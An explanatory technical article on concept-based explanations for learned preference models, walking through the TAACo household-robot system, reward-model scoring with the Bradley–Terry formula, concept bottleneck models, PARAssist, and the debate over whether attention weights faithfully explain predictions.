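# Explaining learned preference models through abstract concepts, and how faithful the explanations are

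## Preference models, concepts and two ways to judge an explanation

A preference model is trained to predict which behaviour or answer a person would prefer in a given case. A household robot can use one to decide whether to do a chore, and developers of language models use them to score answers. Most preference models give a verdict without a reason. Some first rate the case on human concepts such as "fragile", "noisy" or "helpful", then compute the verdict from those ratings, which the user can read as reasons. Such an explanation reads like something a person might have said, but it is harder to establish whether it reflects what actually determined the verdict.

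### What goes in and what comes out

*Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (Patel and Chernova, 2024) describes TAACo, a system that adapts a household robot to one user. TAACo takes in a chore (the action, the wider activity it belongs to, and the objects and places involved) and a few facts about the household, such as whether the user is asleep or guests are present. It then selects one of four behaviours: do the chore now, do it later, remind the user, or leave it alone.

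One of the older adults Patel and Chernova interviewed was glad to have the robot arrange pots and pans, but not during sleep, so a single fact about the household can change the right output from "now" to "later". One person trusted a robot to mix cake batter from a recipe, while another, who was particular about cooking, wanted to do it personally, so the model has to learn each user's preference. Asking users to write their own rules would also be impractical, because Patel and Chernova calculate that covering 100 scenarios would take an average of 76.5 rules.

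The other running example is a reward model, which is a preference model for a language model's answers. It takes in a prompt and one answer and returns a single score. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that get high scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the usual reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's internal representation of the text into a score. It learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected.

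*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) contains a pair of answers that will be useful throughout. Both respond to a prompt about the health benefits of regular exercise. In the short one, exercise "improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress". The padded one makes much the same points in about four times as many words, with "muscular fortification" in place of stronger muscles.

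### The Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model scores one answer at a time, but the human data are comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. It gives each item a positive strength p, and the probability that a judge picks A over B is A's share of the total:

P(A over B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, turns this into

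P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a reward model gives the padded answer a score of 2.0 and the short one 1.0. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person would pick the padded answer about 73% of the time. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same prediction, because the prediction depends only on the difference, so a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

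Training uses the same quantity. The loss for each pair is −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected one). In this example, the loss is about 0.31 if the annotator chose the padded answer and about 1.31 if the annotator chose the short one. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

The formula is more a convenience than a theory of how people choose. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that it assumes preferences depend only on differences in reward and are transitive (someone who picks A over B and B over C will probably pick A over C), and that real preferences violate both assumptions. The robot case does not need the formula, since TAACo picks one of four behaviours directly.

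A score of 2.0 alone doesn't show which features of an answer produced it. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the influence of individual features by rewriting answers so that one feature became stronger while the rest stayed roughly the same, then comparing the models' choices with the majority vote of three people. The models favoured the wordier version in 60.1% of cases. Across five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The training data seems to be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, where only one of the two answers used a list, annotators had chosen the answer with the list 65.5% of the time, and a model can learn from such a pattern to favour lists in general. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models also respond to the order of the answers and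 even to redundant whitespace.

### Concept bottlenecks

One response is to design the model so that its reasons are visible. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this idea its current form, although versions for recognising faces and animals go back to 2009. In this model, a concept encoder g turns the raw case x into a short list of concept scores, and a head f turns those scores into the output, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The head receives only the scores, a restriction known as the bottleneck.

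Their main example is grading the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays. The encoder scores ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the head computes a grade from those ten scores. A radiologist who notices that a "bone spur" is really an image artefact can correct that score and see how the grade changes.

This works only because the output is computed from the scores alone. If a network predicts the concepts and the grade in parallel from the same X-ray, editing a concept doesn't change the grade. If the head gets both the concepts and the X-ray, an edit has some effect, but the head may still be detecting the bone spur from the image. Koh and colleagues also looked for concepts inside an ordinary network that hadn't been trained on them, and the readings were less accurate than a bottleneck's.

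On the X-rays, the bottleneck models did about as well as an ordinary network or slightly better, but on a task of telling 200 bird species apart, they got between 20% and 24% of the images wrong, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. Replacing just two of the X-ray model's predicted concepts with their true values cut its typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grading scale from 0 to 3. These corrections came from recorded labels rather than a radiologist at work, so the result shows what perfect corrections would do.

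Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- Independent: the encoder learns to predict the concepts, the head learns from the true concept values, and the two meet only when the model is in use.
- Sequential: the encoder learns first, and the head then learns from the encoder's own imperfect scores.
- Joint: both learn at once, by minimising the error on the task plus λ times the error on the concepts.

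When λ is zero, nothing ties the middle layer to the concept names, and the model is an ordinary network. With λ at 0.01 in the X-ray task, replacing the model's concept scores with the true ones made its grades slightly worse, because the head had learned to use scores that no longer quite matched names such as "bone spur". Information in a score beyond what its name covers is called leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tumour-grade score that comes to encode whether the cancer has spread.

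Preference models exist at both ends of this range. TAACo is closest to the sequential scheme. GPT-4 rates each chore on the concepts, with no training on the user, and the head learns that user's preferences from the ratings. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) train a reward model jointly in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*. The model scores each answer on ten concepts, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and adds the scores using weights that depend on the prompt. Bottlenecks have also grown since 2020. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces their spread from classifiers to generative models and presents a language model with more than a hundred thousand concepts.

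A correction changes only the model's number. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may be an excellent sign of arthritis without causing it. Changing the swelling score should therefore change the predicted grade, even though inducing swelling in a patient would not bring on the disease. Likewise, "The robot would have done the chore if the fragility score had been lower" is a statement about the robot's model and does not establish that fragility is why the user objects.

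### Faithful and plausible

If the reward model ranked the padded answer about exercise higher purely because it was longer, the true explanation would be that it has more words, which most people would consider a poor reason to prefer an answer. Many people would be satisfied to hear that the answer is more helpful, but that would be false as an account of the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. If a preference model favors a response because it is longer, "more helpful" is a plausible but unfaithful explanation, while "more words" is faithful but not very plausible. They give the example of a component that learns to write explanations by imitating ones that people wrote. It will learn to write plausible explanations,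 but nothing in its training ties them to the model's computation. They worry most that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, will believe the explanation shows how the model made the prediction.

A faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer, and it may be most useful then because it can expose the mistake. An explanation that is plausible may instead hide the mistake. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites work in which people found language models' explanations of their own predictions persuasive even when the predictions were wrong.

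Several of Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendations apply directly to concept models. They advise against having people judge faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. They also advise against testing faithfulness by comparing an explanation with a "correct" one supplied by a person, because this tests whether the explanation matches what the model should have relied on. Finally, they recommend that models described by their makers as inherently interpretable pass the same tests as any others.

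TAACo's main evidence does not meet this demanding standard. Patel and Chernova write that the system explains its decisions faithfully, but they measure explanation accuracy by how often the model's top reason appears among the reasons the user gave, counting only correct recommendations. Such agreement is a sensible thing to want from a household robot, but it measures plausibility and leaves open whether the explanations are faithful.

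Jacovi and Goldberg did not think an explanation could be perfectly faithful, because it is shorter than the computation it describes and must leave something out. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness and rely on indirect tests with differing assumptions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

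### Three questions about a concept explanation

When a robot leaves a vase alone and gives "fragile" as the reason, at least three things could be wrong, and a test for one may not detect the others.

A high rate of correct "fragile" scores does not show that the score tracks fragility. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bird model can get "curved beak" right by recognising the species from the rest of the bird. The score is then correct on ordinary photographs but does not measure the beak. Correcting it is also risky, because the head has learned to use the score as evidence of the species.

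One way to judge an explanation is to check whether the score determined the recommendation in the way the explanation implies. Even a perfect fragility score does not explain the robot's behaviour if the head barely used it, or if the decision depended on some other input. Saralajew and colleagues treat this as a distinct failure, and find it in a popular variant of the bottleneck whose predictions cannot be reconstructed from the scores it displays. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) recommends supplying the true concepts and seeing whether the predictions improve. That is better evidence than the scores alone, although a model could improve on average and still give the wrong reason in a particular case.

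One way to judge an explanation is by whether it helps the user predict the robot's next move, catch an error or correct a concept. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with 705 participants and found that concept bottlenecks could improve people's decisions, but only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people changed them.

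A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon do better, because the sensible-looking highlights accompany the right answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model reached its answers.

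## From household task to recommended assistance through concept scores

Making a smoothie, one of the test cases Patel and Chernova give for TAACo, is simple enough to follow from start to finish. GPT-4 produces ratings, and a small network turns them into a behaviour.

### Rating the chore

TAACo takes a chore as text in four slots. In one example, the action is putting fruits in the blender, and the wider activity is making a smoothie. The objects are a blender, the kitchen counter, an apple, a banana and a strawberry, and the location is the kitchen. It is the weekend and the user is in a rush. The correct output is to leave the chore alone, because this user enjoys making food.

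Any phrase can fill a slot, so nobody has to list the possible chores in advance. But the list of objects leaves out what each object is for. In one interview answer, the robot was allowed to pour oil into a pan on the stove. In another, it was not allowed to turn the stove on at all, because of the risk of fire. The object list includes the stove in both cases, and Patel and Chernova give this omission as one reason TAACo can fail.

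GPT-4 scores each part of the chore from 1 to 10 on each concept that applies to that kind of part. For example, "makes a lot of noise" applies to actions, and "can easily hurt someone" applies to objects. Each person's list ended up with 23 to 27 concepts. TAACo then subtracts 1 from each score and divides by 9, so the scores range from 0 to 1. The scores in this table are invented, but the concepts come from Patel and Chernova's examples.

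| Part of the chore | Concept | GPT-4's score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action: putting fruits in the blender | People who enjoy making food might prefer to do it themselves | 9 | 0.89 |
| Action: putting fruits in the blender | Makes a lot of noise | 8 | 0.78 |
| Object: blender | Can easily hurt someone | 6 | 0.56 |
| Object: banana | Can easily hurt someone | 1 | 0 |

The first concept applies only if the user is a keen cook. GPT-4 scores whether keen cooks would want to do this kind of action themselves, and the score is the same for every user. A score of 0.89 therefore doesn't show that this user is a keen cook. The network has to infer that from the user's other answers, perhaps from a refusal to let the robot mix cake batter.

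Each prompt contains one part of the chore and one concept. GPT-4 gets no information about the user, the rest of the chore or past feedback, so TAACo can store a score and reuse it in any household. But this also means GPT-4 rates the banana without being told that it is about to go into a blender.

### Turning the scores into a choice

Each score becomes one input to the network, made of three lists of 32 numbers joined end to end. The lists represent the type of part (action, activity, object or location), the concept and the score. To get the list for the concept, TAACo runs the concept's name through RoBERTa, a language model that gives similar phrases similar numbers, and then through a small learned layer. That should help the network apply what it has learned about one concept to another with a similar meaning.

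The network receives a score of 0.56 for some object hurting someone, but not the word "blender" or anything else that identifies the object. This makes TAACo a fairly strict bottleneck. It can still name the blender in an explanation, because each input corresponds to one part of the chore. The only other inputs are eight yes/no facts about the situation, which a user can read as easily as the concepts. They are in the same format, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For the smoothie, "user is in a rush" and "weekend" are 1, and the other six, including "user is asleep", are 0.

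The inputs then pass through a two-layer transformer. In each layer, every position takes in a mixture of the information at all positions, in proportions called attention weights. This lets the network combine inputs, so that noise can count for more when the user is asleep. One extra position starts with no information about the chore and gathers it from the others. After the second layer, a classifier turns the information at that position into a probability for each of the four behaviours.

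Suppose TAACo gives these probabilities for the smoothie: 62% for no action, 25% for doing it now, 8% for doing it later and 5% for a reminder. TAACo picks the most probable behaviour, so the robot leaves the fruit alone. TAACo made the same choice in the real test, and its reason matched the user's. It takes its reasons from the attention weights, which Patel and Chernova also train to match the reasons users give.

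For each chore in the training data, the penalty on the recommendation is −log of the probability the network gave to the behaviour the user wanted. Here that would be −log 0.62, or about 0.48. The network has 909,000 adjustable numbers, which is a lot for learning from 40 chores or fewer, and training goes over those chores 1,700 times.

The network trains only on the user's data, which Patel and Chernova present as a privacy advantage because their feedback can stay in the home. The protection is only partial, since GPT-4 runs on OpenAI's servers and any part of a chore without a stored score has to be sent there.

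Patel and Chernova compared TAACo with two other methods, and both got the smoothie wrong. One was GPT-4 by itself, with the user's full history of training answers and reasons in the prompt. It chose to make the smoothie now, giving the reason that making a smoothie is food preparation, which is true but isn't evidence of what this user wants. The other method turns each past reason into a rule, such as "if the electric drill is involved, do nothing", and takes a majority vote of the rules that apply. No rule applied to the smoothie, so the method used its default, which is to do the chore now.

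### Five people's chores

The data come from long interviews with five people, two men and three women, aged 65 to 85. Patel and Chernova described scenarios to each participant, such as a robot about to pour oil into a pan while helping with a meal. They asked how the robot should respond, why, whether the answer would change in certain conditions, and where else the participant would want the same behaviour. Participants could skip chores that did not fit their lives and add others.

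The interviews produced preferences on 74 to 85 chores per person, covering 173 distinct chores across 60 broader activities. Participants answered in their own words, and the researchers extracted the concepts afterwards. The answers are about imagined situations, so the data can't show whether someone who says they are happy for a robot to fold the laundry would feel differently once it is moving around their bedroom.

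The five people often disagreed. Patel and Chernova measured this with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which they agree, and p_e is the share expected if each person kept the same overall mix of answers but gave them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

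Suppose two people each want the robot to act on 60% of chores and leave the other 40% alone. By chance they would both say "act" on 36% of chores and both say "leave it" on 16%, so p_e is 0.52. If they actually agree on 63% of chores, kappa is 0.11 / 0.48, or about 0.23.

Patel and Chernova found an average kappa of 0.23 across pairs of participants. Two people with that kappa can still agree on well over half of the chores, and there is no settled threshold for what counts as low. But 0.23 is far below 1, which would mean perfect agreement, and a robot that gave all five people the same service would often get it wrong.

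### How often TAACo was right

Patel and Chernova trained a separate model for each person and tested it on chores left out of its training data. With feedback on 40 chores, TAACo picked the behaviour the user wanted 70.9% of the time.

The paper reports TAACo's 70.9% accuracy as a gain of 16% over GPT-4 and 54% over the rules. The 54% is a relative gain, not a difference in percentage points. The rule system was right on 46% of chores: 17% where a learned rule applied, and 29% where no rule applied and doing the chore now happened to be correct. TAACo's accuracy is 1.54 times that, a difference of about 25 points. If the GPT-4 comparison is also relative, GPT-4 was right about 61% of the time and TAACo leads it by about 10 points.

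| Method, with 40 chores of feedback | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|
| Rules | 46% |
| TAACo without concepts | 58.5% |
| GPT-4 alone | about 61% (implied by the relative gain) |
| TAACo | 70.9% |

With feedback on only 10 chores, TAACo and GPT-4 did about equally well, which makes sense because GPT-4 starts with a good idea of what most people want. TAACo pulled ahead as the number of examples grew. The rule system barely improved, because new chores rarely had enough in common with old ones for a rule to apply.

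Comparing TAACo with its "without concepts" version best shows what the concepts do. Patel and Chernova replaced the concept names and scores with a text embedding (the list of numbers that a language model produces for a phrase) of each part of the chore. Accuracy fell by 12.4 points, to slightly below the figure implied for GPT-4, so without its concepts TAACo would probably have lost its advantage over simply asking GPT-4.

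This is a better result for concepts than Koh and colleagues got on bird photographs, where the bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat. The likely reason is the small amount of data. Forty chores are too few for the network to learn from scratch that a drill and a blender have something in common, but if GPT-4 has already rated both as dangerous, the network only has to learn how this user feels about dangerous objects.

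But the comparison changes more than one thing. The full system uses GPT-4's judgements about every part of the chore, while the reduced one uses only text embeddings. Some of the 12.4 points may therefore come from GPT-4's knowledge rather than from its expression as concept scores. Without concept inputs, the reduced system also can't be trained to match the concepts users state, and that training improves predictions too. The result is good evidence that GPT-4's concept scores are useful inputs, but it doesn't show that the concept TAACo names is the one that decided a particular case.

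### What kinds of mistakes it made

A robot that cooks when it shouldn't is a different problem from one that forgets to cook, so Patel and Chernova divided the mistakes by their practical effect:

- Doing a prohibited task: the robot acts, now or later, when the user wanted a reminder or no action.
- Skipping a task: the robot does nothing when the user wanted it to act or to give a reminder.
- Bad timing: the robot acts now when the user wanted it later, or the reverse.
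- Unnecessary interaction: the robot gives a reminder that the user did not want.

TAACo made mistakes in about 29% of cases, including 9% in which it did a prohibited task. Most of its mistakes were skipped tasks, whereas GPT-4 and the rule system erred mostly by doing prohibited ones. The rule system inevitably makes this kind of mistake because it does the task whenever no rule applies.

Patel and Chernova conclude that TAACo is conservative and tends not to act when it is uncertain. That may be true for these five people, and most users would presumably rather find a dish unwashed than have the robot use a stove they had told it to leave alone. But the training penalty treats all wrong behaviours alike and so doesn't favour caution, which means that another user's answers could produce a less cautious robot. Skipping a task is also a problem if the user was relying on the robot to do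 it.

Some failures come from too few training examples. One participant did not want the robot to touch their pet, but neither of the two pet-grooming chores was in the training data, so TAACo could not learn this preference. Another participant minded the robot putting away laundry only when they were near the closet, where space is tight. To predict this, the network has to connect three things (moving around, a tight space and the user's presence) that rarely occur together in 40 chores.

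### What five people can show

The five participants gave about 400 answers, roughly 80 each, so the answers are not independent. If they were, chance error on a 71% accuracy would be a little over 2 points either way, and a 10-point lead over GPT-4 would be unlikely to come from a lucky selection of chores.

Zuidersma, Riese and colleagues (2020) explain in *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* that the statistical power of a study of one person depends on how many observations it has of that person. To make a claim about a population, researchers also have to show that the finding holds for all or most of a representative sample. So TAACo's data provide some evidence of how well the method works for these five people, but very little evidence of what share of older adults it would suit. The data don't cover younger people or families who share a robot.

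There is a reasonable case for small studies. Smith and Little (2018) point out in *Small is beautiful* that vision research often relies on two or three observers and has produced solid results, because each participant makes a very large number of judgements and serves as a replication of the experiment. If an effect appears separately in every participant, the researchers have in a sense already repeated their study.

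TAACo's evaluation gets only part of this benefit. Eighty answers per person is modest compared with a vision experiment, and Smith and Little's examples come from a field where people differ little, whereas TAACo is built on the premise that they differ a lot. Smith and Little also want researchers to examine each participant separately, but Patel and Chernova's main accuracy figures combine all five. A system that beat GPT-4 by 25 points for two people and tied with it for the other three would have the same 10-point average lead but would be much less convincing.

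The comparison with GPT-4 is also dated, since it used a model available in 2024. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* listed several GPT-4 versions for removal from its API on October 23, 2026. A newer model might well predict a user's preferences better from the same history, but it could also improve TAACo, which relies on GPT-4 for its concept scores. There seems to be plenty of room for improvement, since accuracy rose to 0.89 when Patel and Chernova corrected the scores using the participants' own reasons.

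Newer evidence on related tasks doesn't settle which of the two would gain more. *InterSocialBench* (2026) compares seven recent models, including GPT-5.6-sol, with people's preferences for how a companion robot should behave in social situations. When the models voted as personas, their votes matched people's choices better than a baseline that always favoured generally popular actions. But the voting used no human answers as training data, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current model would do with 40 examples from one user.

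### Learning from the demands of a task

TAACo requires its user to state their preferences. PARAssist, a 2026 system from a robotics lab at the University of Toronto, learns them by observing which tasks a person does alone and which they ask a robot to do.

PARAssist's concepts are the physical and cognitive demands of a task. It uses 15 for help at home, including reaching overhead, bending down, grip strength and memory. They come from standard assessments of people's capacity for work and daily living. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, rates each demand as low, medium or high, and PARAssist converts the ratings to 0, 1 and 2.

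The head is a logistic regression, which is far simpler than TAACo's transformer. It multiplies each rating d by a learned weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability with the same σ function that appears in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(user wants help) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₁₅d₁₅)

Suppose one user's weight on reaching overhead is 2, the constant is −2, and the other weights are zero. Taking a shirt down from the top of a dryer has a rating of 2 for reaching, so the probability is σ(2), or about 88%. Picking a sock up off the floor has a rating of 0, so the probability is σ(−2), or about 12%.

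PARAssist uses these predictions to interpret vague requests. When a user says "help me with the laundry", GPT-5.4 proposes ten possible tasks based on what the camera shows and what the user has been doing. PARAssist then ranks the tasks by how relevant they are to the user's recent history and how likely this user is to want help with them.

The researchers tested this on three patterns of behaviour, in which a user asked for help with reaching high, bending down, or heavy lifting. Each pattern included eight clear requests before the vague one about laundry. In 29 of 30 trials, at least one of the top two suggestions fitted the user's pattern and helped to start the washing. This fell to 25 of 30 when the researchers gave the vision-language model less time to reason.

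The learned preferences made a difference to the suggestions. When the researchers removed them from the ranking, neither of the top two suggestions fitted the pattern in 7 of 10 reaching trials and 6 of 10 lifting trials. The bending scenario was a weaker test, because the sock on the floor was so visible that the system tended to suggest picking it up even without them.

However, these patterns were easy to learn. The user who wanted help with reaching never reached high without it, and real people are unlikely to be so consistent. In a second set of experiments, at a university reception desk, members of the research group played all the parts. The researchers have not yet studied outside users, so PARAssist has less evidence about real preferences than TAACo does, even though TAACo's evidence comes from only five people.

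PARAssist's explanations also reflect only part of how it makes its predictions. A vision-language model writes them from the highly rated demands, without using the weights of the logistic regression that helps decide which task PARAssist suggests.

The explanation can mention a concept even when the regression gives it no weight. This could happen with memory if a task has high ratings for both reaching overhead and memory, but the user has only ever wanted help with reaching.

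An explanation can also omit a demand that mattered. In the lifting scenario, one of the tasks the user asked the robot to do had an average strength rating of only 1.1, close to medium, while the tasks the user did alone had ratings of 0. The regression can learn from that difference, but an explanation that covers only high ratings would not mention strength for that task.

Logistic regression is one of the easiest models to explain. Multiplying each demand's rating by its weight shows how much that demand raised or lowered the prediction, and PARAssist already has both numbers.

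## Reading reasons from attention and training them to match the user's

Unlike PARAssist's regression, TAACo's transformer has no single weight for each concept, so Patel and Chernova read its reasons from the trained attention weights in the last layer. On about three quarters of the chores it gets right, TAACo gives a reason that the user also gave, but this match doesn't show how much the reason affected the decision.

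### From an attention weight to a reason

The weight that counts, w, is an input's share of what the output position (the one the classifier reads) takes in during the last layer. TAACo converts it into a probability that this input is the reason:

P(input is the reason) = 1 − e^(−w)

The explanation is the input with the highest probability. It can be a concept attached to one part of the chore, such as "makes a lot of noise" for the action, or a fact about the household, such as the user being in a rush.

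Suppose that for the smoothie, w is 0.6 for "people who enjoy making food might prefer to do it themselves" and 0.1 for noise. The probabilities are 0.45 and 0.10, so TAACo's explanation is the first of these. Comparing the weights directly would give the same result, because the probability always rises with w. The formula only matters for training, which needs a probability to compare with what the user said.

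Attention weights in a standard transformer add up to 1, so w can't be more than 1. TAACo would therefore give an input at most a 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%, probability of being the reason, even if the output position attended only to that input. It would be a mistake to read this number as the system's confidence.

The training penalty for an input is −log P if the user named it as a reason and −log(1 − P), which simplifies to w, if the user did not.

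| Weight w | Probability | Penalty if the user named it | Penalty if the user did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 2.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

Because of the ceiling, the total penalty for a chore with one stated reason can't fall below 0.46. With two stated reasons, the minimum is 1.87, reached when the network splits the weight evenly between them. These minimums do little harm by themselves, since training responds to changes in the penalty, and the penalty is still lowest when all the weight is on the inputs the user named. But the network can always lower the penalty by moving weight away from inputs the user didn't name, including ones that help it predict what the user wants.

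### Why the largest weight can mislead

By the last layer, each position holds information from other inputs as well as its own. Take the user who didn't want pots and pans arranged during sleep because of the noise. The first layer could copy "user is asleep" into the noise position. If the last layer then put most of its weight on that position, TAACo would give noise as the reason, even if its prediction had depended on the user being asleep. Patel and Chernova deliberately use the last layer's weights so that other inputs can influence them through the earlier layer. This helps TAACo choose a reason that suits the situation, but it also weakens the connection between a position and the concept it is named after.

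Information can also reach the classifier without passing through the last layer's attention. In a standard transformer, a residual connection adds each layer's result to what a position already holds. The output position gathers information in the first layer too, and the residual connection carries it forward regardless of the later attention weights. To simplify, suppose the first layer contributes 2 points in favour of leaving the fruit alone and the last layer adds 0.1, nearly all of it from the concept about enjoying food. TAACo would name that concept as the reason for the decision, even though the first layer contributed almost all of the score.

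A weight also doesn't show whether a concept counted for or against the recommendation, because weights are never negative. One user wanted the robot to water the plants because they were in a rush, although they were particular about their plants. Being particular is presumably a reason for the user to water them instead, but the recorded explanation includes both concepts. If TAACo recommended that the robot water the plants, and its explanation was that the user is particular about them, the evaluation would count that explanation as correct.

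Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They removed or masked the input with the largest weight and checked whether the model's confidence in its answer fell. If it rose, the input had been evidence against the answer. With plain attention weights, confidence rose in 31% of cases for a set of customer reviews, 28% for news articles and 40% for questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient (how much, and in which direction, the output would change if the weight rose slightly) cut these rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. TAACo could adopt the same correction with little extra work.

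TAACo's formula also leaves out the concept score. A network might learn that a chore is fine for the robot when nothing involved is dangerous, and put its largest weight on "can easily hurt someone" for a banana that scores 0 on that concept. Read literally, the explanation would be that the banana can easily hurt someone. Training on users' reasons probably makes this rare, since people tend to name concepts that apply.

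### The dispute over attention

Researchers in natural language processing have argued about these problems since Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). Most of their experiments used networks that read a text in both directions, so each word's representation also contains information about the other words. They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the output when the word is left out.

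The rankings from attention and gradients agreed only loosely. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, their agreement was about 0.4 for sentences from film reviews and about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the figures were about 0.69 and 0.65. This suggests that mixing caused much of the disagreement, and TAACo's first layer does the same kind of mixing.

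Jain and Wallace also held the rest of a trained network fixed and searched for other attention weights that gave the same output. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but moving the emphasis to "was" gave nearly the same prediction. This makes it hard to say that the network classified the review as negative because of "waste".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced those alternative weights. A network learns its attention together with its other parameters, and replacing the weights separately for each text leaves so much freedom that finding an alternative is unsurprising. They also argued that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

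For a fairer test, they trained whole networks to copy the original's predictions while producing different attention weights. This worked, but the weights differed less than those found by hand. They then used both sets of weights as fixed settings in a simpler model that processes each word separately. On long film reviews, the simple model scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones (1 is perfect), so the original weights held real information about which words matter. But on a set of medical records about anaemia, the two sets of weights did equally well.

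The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that someone looking for the one true account of a prediction should be wary of attention, and they defend its use mainly where a plausible explanation is enough. They also found tasks where attention could not have explained much, because setting all the weights equal barely changed the results. On one news task, the score fell from 0.964 to 0.960. The same check would be easy to run on TAACo.

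More recently, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that forbid a language model to use a particular word. In cases with a strong pull towards that word, its mention in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model broke the rule and 1.2% when it obeyed. "Do not" received 0.6% either way. These weights are nearly identical, so this measure of attention does not explain why the model obeyed in some cases and not in others.

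### What TAACo's explanation accuracy measures

Patel and Chernova report that, with feedback on 40 chores, TAACo had an explanation accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.53 for GPT-4 and 0.41 for the rule system. Explanation accuracy is how often a method's top reason matched one of the user's, counting only chores where the user gave a reason and the method chose the right behaviour.

The three methods were tested differently. The rule system has no concepts, so it only had to identify the right part of the chore, such as the electric drill. GPT-4 did not keep to the required format, so Patel and Chernova had it judge whether its own reasons matched the user's, which may well have made the scoring lenient. Both differences seem more likely to have helped the rule system and GPT-4 than to have hurt them, which makes TAACo's lead more convincing.

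However, the rule system's score of 0.41 is a poor measure of the quality of its reasons. A missing reason counts as wrong, and the system could give a reason for only 37% of the chores it got right, because most of its correct choices came from the default, which has no rule to cite. Its low score seems to come almost entirely from these missing reasons.

Each method's reasons are also graded on a different set of chores, because only those where it predicted the behaviour correctly count. Multiplying behaviour accuracy by reason accuracy roughly estimates how often each method got both right, assuming results would have been similar on chores without a stated reason.

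| Method | Correct behaviour | Correct reason, given correct behaviour | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 46% | 41% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | about 61% | 53% | about 32% |
| TAACo | 70.9% | 73.6% | 52% |

On about half of new chores, TAACo does what the user wants and gives a reason the user would recognise. This is useful for a household robot and much better than the alternatives.

But agreement with the user measures plausibility, so it can't support the claim that TAACo explains its decisions faithfully. A robot that truthfully reported an odd reason would score zero. The metric also ignores the chores the robot gets wrong, so a separate program that was good at guessing users' reasons would score just as well if it were attached to a robot that chose behaviours at random.

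Unlike the metric, the bottleneck ensures that the recommendation came from the concept scores and household facts. But a typical chore has dozens of these inputs, and the bottleneck doesn't show which of them mattered.

Leaving out wrong recommendations also removes the cases where a faithful explanation would be most useful. Patel and Chernova left them out to avoid penalising a model for explaining a wrong answer incorrectly, which is fair, because a user has no reasons for a behaviour they did not want. In one case excluded from the 74%, TAACo recommended leaving the pots and pans alone altogether while the user was asleep, and its explanation was that a pot involves an open flame. This is probably the most informative explanation in the paper, because it points to a bad concept score from GPT-4.

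The highlighted open flame is also weak evidence that the weights reflect something the network used, since no user would have given that reason for putting away pots. But the network may have learned to highlight open flames from chores where users did mention them.

### Two readings of the explanation loss

During training, TAACo minimises the penalty on its recommendation plus 20 times the penalty on its explanation. Patel and Chernova tested what the explanation penalty contributes by training the system without it.

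| | With explanation loss | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation accuracy | 73.6% | 26.4% |
| Correct behaviour | 70.9% | 64.4% |

Even 26.4% is well above chance. The smoothie has eight parts, and if TAACo's 23 to 27 concepts are spread evenly over the four kinds of part, each part has about six. That gives 48 concept inputs, plus eight household facts, so a random guess at a single reason would be right about 2% of the time. Always naming the user's most common reason would do better. The attention weights seem to reflect some of what users care about even before they are trained to match users' reasons.

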